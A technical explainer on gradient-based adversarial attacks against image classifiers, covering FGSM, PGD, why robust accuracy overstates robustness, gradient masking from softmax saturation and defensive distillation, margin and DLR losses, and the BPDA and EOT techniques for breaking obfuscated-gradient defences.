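# Gradient masking, local optima and momentum in adversarial attacks on neural networks

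## How gradient attacks are used to measure robustness

A gradient attack uses the derivative of a neural network's loss to search for a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Researchers run these attacks mostly on image classifiers, and mostly to measure robustness. They attack a set of test images and count how many the network still classifies correctly. If the search fails on an image that a small change could make the network misclassify, the count overstates the network's robustness. Some published figures have been too high by tens of percentage points for this reason. The search can fail because the gradient carries no useful information, which researchers call gradient masking, or because the search settles at a local optimum, a point that small steps cannot improve on although better points exist. Momentum, which carries part of the attack's earlier steps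 into the current one, is one of several remedies that researchers have tried.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image stored as pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each of $K$ classes. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

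$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

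Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Under the max-norm ($\ell_\infty$), no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the max-norm, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) admit that real attackers do not obey such limits. They defend the setting because it makes claims of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under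 it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

To look for an adversarial example, the attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The attacker wants to change the predicted label, but labels change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient. The attack therefore uses cross-entropy, which varies smoothly, as a surrogate. However, a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. With ten classes, a network that gives the correct class 11% and spreads the rest evenly is still right at a loss of 2.2, while one that gives the correct class 49% and a single other class 51% is wrong at a loss of only 0.7. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that attacks on such surrogate losses overestimate the robustness of trained classifiers.

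### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $g = \nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. A small change $\delta$ to $x$ raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The max-norm limits each $\delta_i$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ is $\epsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. A pixel value with a small slope therefore moves as far as one with a steep slope.

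The gain, $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, grows with the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ an average $|g_i|$ of just 0.01 gives a gain of nearly 1. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to raise one network's error rate to 89.4%.

For a two-class linear model, the FGSM step is exactly the worst change within the budget. A deep network's loss bends, and the slope at $x$ may say little about the loss a full $\epsilon$ away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each, a method now usually called I-FGSM:

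$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x .$$

Clipping returns any pixel that has left the budget or the valid brightness range to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. They called all the resulting images adversarial but warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

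Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x + \text{random noise within the budget}.$$

The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. In the max-norm, this is the same as the clipping in I-FGSM, so in practice PGD differs from I-FGSM in its random start. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider running both attacks less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

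A random start also makes it worthwhile to repeat the attack, because each run begins elsewhere in the budget and may climb to a different point, and the attacker needs only one run to succeed. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier research got good results with at least ten starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find points with a much higher loss than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated points of this kind might exist where such attacks rarely arrive. The conjecture is based on the networks they examined, and a defence that damages the gradient can defeat PGD from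 every starting point.

Papers differ on whether an attack maximises or minimises its objective. Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as descent on the negative loss, although their formula ascends the loss itself. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM has a minus sign because the loss there is low when the network picks the wrong class chosen by the attacker. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) minimise a margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, which becomes negative once the network errs. Maximising a loss and minimising its negative are the same computation, so a point where an attack gets stuck may be called a local maximum in one paper and a local minimum in another, and "local optimum" covers both.

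### Why robust accuracy can only overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. It remains the standard measure. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports it under PGD, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and the four-attack suite AutoAttack. Robust accuracy does not distinguish between images that have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget and images that have one the attack missed.

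If a network correctly classifies 1,000 test images and attack A makes it misclassify 500 of them, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. Suppose attack B then succeeds on 200 of the remaining 500. Those 200 were vulnerable all along, so the 50% figure was too high, and the best available figure is now 30%. A third attack might lower it further but cannot raise it, because a valid adversarial example remains valid even if other attacks fail on the same image.

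B can look weaker than A when each is measured alone. Suppose that B also breaks 250 of the images that A broke. On its own, B then fails to break 550 images, giving a robust accuracy of 55%, and a table listing the attacks separately would suggest that A was enough. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image, rather than the worst average from any single attack.

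In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) applied four attacks to a defence by Xiao and colleagues that had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. One attack fooled the model on none of the images it normally classified correctly, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%. The other three reduced it to 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. Only 18.50% of images were still classified correctly under all four attacks.

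Uesato and colleagues formalise this point by defining the true adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the highest loss within the budget. An attack returns one point within the budget, and the loss there cannot exceed the highest. The measured risk is therefore biased downwards, unlike an ordinary test error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. They call the gap between the true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. For one ImageNet defence that removes noise from images before classifying them, accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to 0% under theirs.

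A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. Verification methods prove for some inputs that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and the share of inputs they certify is the lower bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the upper bound from attacks. If an attack succeeds on a fraction $E_1$ of inputs, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified share and $1 - E_1$. In one MNIST example from the paper, that range is 36% to 48%. The range can be far narrower. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST model trained for certification with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, against 93.96% under their attacks, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. But exact verification requires an impractical amount of computation as networks grow, and less demanding methods fail to certify many inputs that are in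 fact robust, so for most models only the attack's figure is available.

Even an exact robust accuracy would be only an average over samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

### Two ways for the search to fail

PGD can miss an adversarial example within the budget for at least two reasons. First, the gradient may be zero, random, or so dominated by tiny bumps in the loss that it doesn't point in a useful direction. More steps of the same kind then achieve little. Second, the gradient may be accurate at every point the attack visits, but following it may lead to a low local maximum of the loss, separated from the adversarial example by a region where the loss is lower. A more accurate gradient wouldn't help in that case, but a new starting point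 or larger steps might.

The distinction between gradient masking and local optima matters for choosing a remedy, though real cases often involve both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list a single-step attack beating an iterative one as a sign of masked gradients, and explain that the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum. Uesato and colleagues start PGD from a random point because masking can create poor local optima near the original image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied networks whose loss curves sharply very close to the data. Adding a small random step before the gradient step made a one-step attack much stronger. This sharp curvature makes the first gradient misleading and can also trap an attack that moves in small steps.

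### White-box attacks and the origin of "gradient masking"

All the attacks above are called white-box attacks because they need full access to the model to compute its gradient. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, sometimes only its predicted labels. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target, which often works because models tend to make the same mistakes.

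Evaluators expected white-box attacks to be the strictest test because an attacker who knows everything about the model can do whatever a less informed one can, and more. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. In the results of Mądry and colleagues, white-box attacks were stronger, as expected. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. But the argument from greater knowledge applies to the best possible white-box attack, and PGD is only one such attack. If the gradient is misleading, an attacker with less information may do better than PGD.

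An early hint came from Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it misclassified 17.9% of new examples made with its own gradient but 19.6% of those made on another network. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, found a much larger gap in the same direction and introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their attacker saw only the target's labels, used them to train a substitute network, and ran FGSM on the substitute. Against a network trained to resist FGSM changes of 0.15, direct white-box FGSM with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while examples transferred from the substitute succeeded on 38.54%. When they trained the target on changes of 0.3 and attacked with 0.4, the direct attack succeeded more often than the transferred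 one, on 29.56% of inputs compared with 10.30%. They concluded that training on very small changes had hidden the directions in which the network was weak without removing the weakness.

Later that year, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explained the term "gradient masking" in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning. Some defences push the model's gradients towards zero during training, so that small changes to an input barely alter the output. The attacker then has no direction to search in. A substitute model trained without the defence still has usable gradients, and adversarial examples found with them often fool the defended model too.

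## Gradients that vanish because the model is too confident

When a classifier is very confident in its answers, the cross-entropy loss is almost flat around the image, and 32-bit arithmetic may round the remaining gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then makes no progress, even though adversarial examples still exist. This is probably the simplest form of gradient masking, and an attacker can often undo it easily by dividing the logits by a constant or switching to another loss.

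### The gradient of the cross-entropy loss

The loss $L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ depends on the image only through the logits. Its derivative is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the correct class's logit and $p_i$ with respect to the logit of any wrong class $i$. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

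The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$. Each bracket is the direction in which wrong class $i$ gains fastest on the correct class, which is what an attacker wants to know, and the loss weights each of these directions by the probability of the class. If the longest bracket has length $M$, then

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le (1 - p_y)\, M .$$

The gradient therefore shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, however steeply the logits themselves change with the image.

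In exact arithmetic, such tiny gradients would not harm FGSM or max-norm PGD, because both use only the sign of each entry, and $10^{-50}$ has the same sign as 10.

The problem is also specific to the untargeted loss, in which the attacker tries to make the correct class less likely. If the attacker instead picks a wrong class $t$ and lowers $-\log p_t$, the gradient is close to $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t$ when the model is confident, with no small factor in front. But this helps only if the software computes the loss directly from the logits. If it first computes $p_t$ as a 32-bit number, $p_t$ may round to zero before the logarithm is taken.

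### From a tiny gradient to an exact zero

The standard 32-bit format starts to lose digits for positive numbers below about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, and the smallest it can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Smaller results underflow, meaning they become exactly zero. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a probability of 0.99999999 is stored as 1.

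Take three classes with logits 120, 0 and −20, the first being correct. The gap between the top two is 120. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, because $e^{120}$ is too large for the format. This leaves

$$e^{0} = 1, \qquad e^{-120} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-53}, \qquad e^{-140} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-61}.$$

Both small terms underflow, so the stored probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0. Every coefficient in the gradient formula is then zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD adds nothing to the image at any step.

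Suppose the image has 3,072 pixel values and the gap changes by an average of 2 per unit change in each value. If the logits were linear, a single FGSM step with $\epsilon = 8/255$ would reduce the gap by $3072 \times 2 \times 8/255 \approx 193$, far more than the 120 needed to change the label. The attack cannot take this step because the gradient of the loss has vanished.

Dividing the logits by 10 gives 12, 0 and −2. This keeps their order, so the classifier's answer doesn't change, but the second class now has a probability of about $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$. The rate of change of the gap also falls by a factor of 10, to 0.2, and a typical gradient entry is about $10^{-6}$. A 32-bit floating-point number can easily represent this, so the attack recovers the sign it needs. Any adversarial example it finds also fools the original model.

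Smaller gaps can also make the gradient inaccurate. At a gap of 30, $p_y$ rounds to 1, but the runner-up's probability, about $10^{-13}$, is still large enough to represent. The term $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$ therefore becomes zero, while the term $p_i \nabla_x z_i$ does not. The attack then raises the wrong class's logit without accounting for how the same pixels affect the correct one, so some of its gradient signs may be wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) identifies both underflow and rounding as main sources of error in attacks that use cross-entropy.

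### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this failure is a defence from 2015. Distillation means training one network on the outputs of another, usually to get a smaller network that performs about as well. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the size the same and used the procedure to make a network harder to attack. It relies on a softmax with a temperature $T$:

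$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender

1. trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100;
2. records its probabilities for every training image, so that a badly written 7 might get the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1";
3. trains a second network of the same design on these soft labels, at the same temperature;
4. sets the temperature back to 1 and puts the second network to use.

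Papernot and colleagues tested this with an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 pixels so that the network predicts a chosen wrong class. At $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

They also measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The mean gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images with the ordinary network and for 7,908 with the distilled network. They took this as a sign that distillation had made the network smoother. They argued that, for fixed logits, the derivative of the softmax output falls as $T$ rises, and that the trained weights keep this low sensitivity once $T$ returns to 1. They called this last step an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

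The assumption of fixed logits is weak because a network trained with its logits divided by 100 can learn logits 100 times larger. Resetting the temperature to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes this reset as a way to make the network's predictions more confident, and the extra confidence flattens the loss.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST. The absolute values of a network's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with distillation at $T = 100$. The attack failed on distilled networks when it used the gradient of the probabilities, because that gradient vanished. The original version, which used the gradient of the logits, also failed. It gave equal weight to every logit, including those of classes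 that had no chance of being predicted, and distillation magnified these irrelevant changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by $T$, applied the softmax and used the gradient of the result, with a slightly different rule for choosing pixels. The distilled network then predicted the attack's chosen class for 96.4% of images, with 36.4 pixels changed on average. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They noted that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned their changes to the attack for distilled networks.

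*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. It compared seven attack losses, some built on probabilities and some on logits, and found that the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. The attacks it settled on used a loss based on the difference between the target's logit and the largest other logit, and they succeeded on every image tried against distilled networks, in each of three norms. An older attack that had failed on distilled networks also worked once it was given a logit-based loss.

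They concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness, though their $\ell_2$ results show slightly more benefit than that. With randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These gains are modest compared with a reported fall in attack success from 95.89% to 0.45%.

Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that found FGSM still fails on distilled networks after the attacker divides the logits by $T$, and they wrote that they could not explain this. The vanishing gradient may therefore not be the full explanation, at least for one-step attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists a black-box attack, along with the attacks by Carlini and Wagner, among those that defeated the defence.

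### Rescaling the logits of a single model

Distillation changes more than the size of the logits, because the defender trains a new network. Croce and Hein isolated the effect of size by taking a single network, a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, and dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in turn. For each divisor, they ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with $\epsilon = 0.031$ in the max-norm, and recorded the robust accuracy on 1,000 test images and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

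All four versions classify every image the same way, so their true robustness is identical. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had hardly any effect. Dividing the logits was enough to restore the gradient and give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

In Croce and Hein's experiments on the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. Under PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps and five restarts, its accuracy was still 78.94%. This figure was the same for all three step sizes they tried, with and without momentum. When they replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on logit differences and kept the rest of the attack the same, accuracy fell to about 40%. The attack on cross-entropy had therefore overestimated the model's robustness by about 39 percentage points.

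Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, which was nearly right. But another evaluator who ran standard PGD on their model could have measured almost twice its real robustness.

The attacker still has to choose the divisor. If it is too small, the zeros remain. If it is very large, all $K$ probabilities approach $1/K$, and the gradient points towards a blend of all the wrong classes, although aiming at the nearest one usually works better. Yu derives a scaling factor meant to minimise the floating-point error and builds it into a modified cross-entropy loss. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this loss produced stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy and the logit-based losses described next.

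### Losses built from logit differences

An attacker can avoid the problem by leaving out the softmax. The margin loss, usually called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i .$$

This loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong, so unlike cross-entropy, its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$, where $i$ is the strongest wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient contains the same difference, but multiplied by the probability of class $i$, which makes it vanish when the model is too confident.

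Dividing all logits by 10 divides the CW loss and its gradient by 10 but leaves every sign alone, so a max-norm attack takes the same steps. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle: a defender who shrank the logits enough would make the CW gradient underflow as well. They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

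where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. A common factor in the logits cancels. So does a common constant added to them, which makes no difference to cross-entropy or CW either. For the logits used earlier, the three losses compare as follows.

| Loss | Logits 120, 0, −20 | Logits 12, 0, −2 | What the division by 10 does to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $7.7 \times 10^{-53}$, stored as 0 | $7.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | Turns an exact zero into a usable gradient |
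| CW | −120 | −12 | Makes it ten times smaller, with the same signs |
| DLR | −0.857 | −0.857 | Nothing |

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for max-norm robustness, using APGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, though, the best CW attack was up to 21 points worse than the best DLR attack, and never more than 5 points better.

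Some differences exceed 5 points at particular settings. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with a step of $\epsilon/10$ left 57.45% accuracy with DLR and 40.37% with CW. One possible reason is that DLR can rise without bringing the model closer to an error. If the third logit in the example falls from −20 to −120, the loss rises from −0.857 to −0.5 while the gap between the top two classes stays at 120.

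DLR also needs at least three classes, and it becomes unreliable when the three largest logits are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. If the top three logits are around 1,000 and differ by 0.0001, the ratio is largely rounding error, and if they are stored as equal, it is zero divided by zero. DLR is invariant to scale in exact arithmetic, but this does not correct rounding errors already present in the logits.

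Some classifiers have an extra class for rejecting an input, which causes a different problem. If the evaluator treats it as an ordinary wrong class, both CW and DLR turn positive as soon as the classifier rejects the image, and the attack stops although the classifier has made no mistake. The evaluator has to leave the rejection logit out of the maximum or target a real class. Croce and Hein give a targeted form of DLR for the second option. Its numerator uses only the logits of the correct class and the target, and its denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in place of the third-largest. AutoAttack uses this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

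No loss of this kind helps if the logits themselves have no useful gradient. Croce and Hein found that DLR overestimated the robustness of a classifier whose output jumps as the image changes. They also kept cross-entropy in AutoAttack. Cross-entropy did better than DLR against most of the randomised defences they tested, which may give the same image a different label on each run. Raising the cross-entropy loss keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has changed, so the image is more likely to stay misclassified from run to run.

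### Vanishing gradients in ordinary models

Distillation and the model by Atzmon and colleagues were attempts at defence, but in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, using grey images of 40 by 50 pixels. None of the models is used in real voting machines. The task is so easy that most of the models got nearly every clear bubble right, and some became extremely confident.

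The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, with a budget of 0.031, and counted the images whose gradient entries were all zero at the first step. For a ResNet-20, a common 20-layer image network, trained on clear bubbles, this happened on all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 empty ones. For a smaller convolutional network, it happened on all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. For a linear classifier, it didn't happen on any image.

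To find the cause, they worked through the last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of about 98, and its gradient was zero. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its gradient was nonzero. They add that PyTorch, the library they used, does some GPU calculations in a lower-precision format by default, which can make zeros more common. They had not tested 64-bit numbers.

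DLR's denominator needs a third logit, and there is none here, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the CW loss. This loses the invariance to scale that the denominator was meant to provide. The loss still worked, as one would expect when the logits are too large rather than too small. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-20 under APGD. "Mixed marks" means the training data also included artificial marks close to the border between filled and empty.

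| Training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Mixed marks | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image completely, so any accuracy above zero in the last column means the attack failed. Momentum did not prevent this failure. PGD and an iterative attack with momentum, both using cross-entropy loss, left the mixed-marks network with 16.6% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255.

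The new loss changed the measured robustness of some models far more than that of others. At the smallest budget, the ResNet-20 trained on mixed marks had appeared robust but was defenceless against attacks using the new loss. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles still withstood every attack at 8/255, the largest change that the researchers considered unnoticeable on screen. Its zero gradients had therefore hidden weaknesses only at larger budgets. For the linear classifier, the two losses gave identical results throughout.

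Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this in undefended classifiers. They considered starting the attack from a random point, where the model might be less confident, but judged this unreliable because zero gradients were so frequent that the attack could encounter them again after its first step.

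## Gradients that are broken, noisy or random

When softmax saturation hides the gradient, the logits still have a useful one, which the attacker can recover by changing the loss. Other defences leave even the logits without a useful gradient. Some insert a step that has no derivative, some add randomness to every prediction, and some pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. The attacker then has to construct a usable gradient, usually by replacing the problematic step with a smooth substitute or by averaging many noisy gradients.

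### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than from training. They describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones before it reaches the network. With ten levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding stays the same if the pixel rises to 0.69, but at 0.71 the seventh entry changes to 1. The derivative of the encoding is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds.

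Stochastic gradients differ from run to run because the defence randomises the input or the network. Xie and colleagues rescaled each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then placed it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and a gradient computed for one may be wrong for the next.

Exploding and vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, each time on its previous output. The chain rule multiplies one derivative per run, and a hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, while a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, works this way, using a generative model (a network trained to imitate the data) to replace each image with a more typical one nearby before classifying it. Song and colleagues thought that vanishing gradients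 and the computation required would prevent anyone from attacking the whole procedure by differentiating through it.

### BPDA: a smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers to get the loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies by the derivatives of each layer in turn until it reaches the image. If the model is a chain of layers $f = f^n \circ \dots \circ f^1$ with output $z$, and $J_j$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $j$, then

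$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top \cdots J_i^\top \cdots J_n^\top \, \nabla_z L .$$

A single bad factor $J_i$ spoils the whole product. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, replaces only that factor. The attacker

1. finds a differentiable function $g$ that behaves roughly like the troublesome layer $f^i$;
2. runs the real model forward, including $f^i$;
3. runs the backward pass with the derivatives of $g$ in place of $J_i$;
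4. takes an ordinary attack step and repeats.

Many defences clean up the image with a preprocessor $t$ before classifying it. Since $t(x) \approx x$, the identity function can serve as the stand-in, and its derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(t(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=t(\hat{x})} .$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the original.

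For thermometer encoding with $l$ levels, Athalye and colleagues used the ramp $\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$. Rounding it up gives the encoding (the paper prints "floor", which would give zeros). The ramp has slope 1 for thresholds below the pixel value and 0 for those above it, so with ten levels, the gradient for a pixel at 0.66 is the sum of the derivatives for its six ones. The approximation is crude because it ignores the entry that would flip next if the pixel became brighter, but it was enough to break the defence.

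The real layer has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the one on thermometer encoding was many times less effective.

BPDA assumes that the real layer responds to a change in its input roughly as the stand-in does. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. But leaving the layer out can be much worse. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) showed this for a defence that compresses every image as a JPEG file. The original evaluation attacked the network without the compression and then tested the resulting images on the full defence, which still classified 74% of them correctly. Replacing the original attack with APGD reduced this to 51%. When Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the compression and a further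 masking layer, and changed the attack to seek confident errors, the defence classified only 1% of their 100 test images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also found a way to avoid differentiating through a long purification procedure. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, and then searches over $z$. They tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image that its generator $G$ can produce. Their attack minimised

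$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier errs and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. It found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, with an average distortion only 1.46 times what the undefended classifier required. These would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN. The real one searches for the nearest image imperfectly, and its errors moved the adversarial examples enough to make them fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

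### EOT: averaging over the defender's randomness

Let $f_r$ be the classifier when its random choices take the value $r$. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, raises the average loss over these choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_j}(x), y).$$

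At each step, the attacker draws $n$ new random settings from the defender's distribution, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image using the average. The attacker has to know this distribution but not the value the defender will draw.

EOT broke the random resizing defense of Xie and colleagues because it uses fresh random draws. Their own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfit to the fixed set. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

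An attack needs more draws when the noise is larger. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and a single draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws gives the correct sign 62% of the time, and averaging 100 draws gives it 84% of the time. Momentum also averages noisy gradients, but those gradients come from successive steps, and the image changes between steps.

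The formula also assumes that the loss has no jumps. A staircase rises, but its slope is zero at almost every point, so averaging sampled slopes gives zero no matter how large the sample. If a model's loss has this shape, the attacker has to compare loss values at different points instead of averaging slopes.

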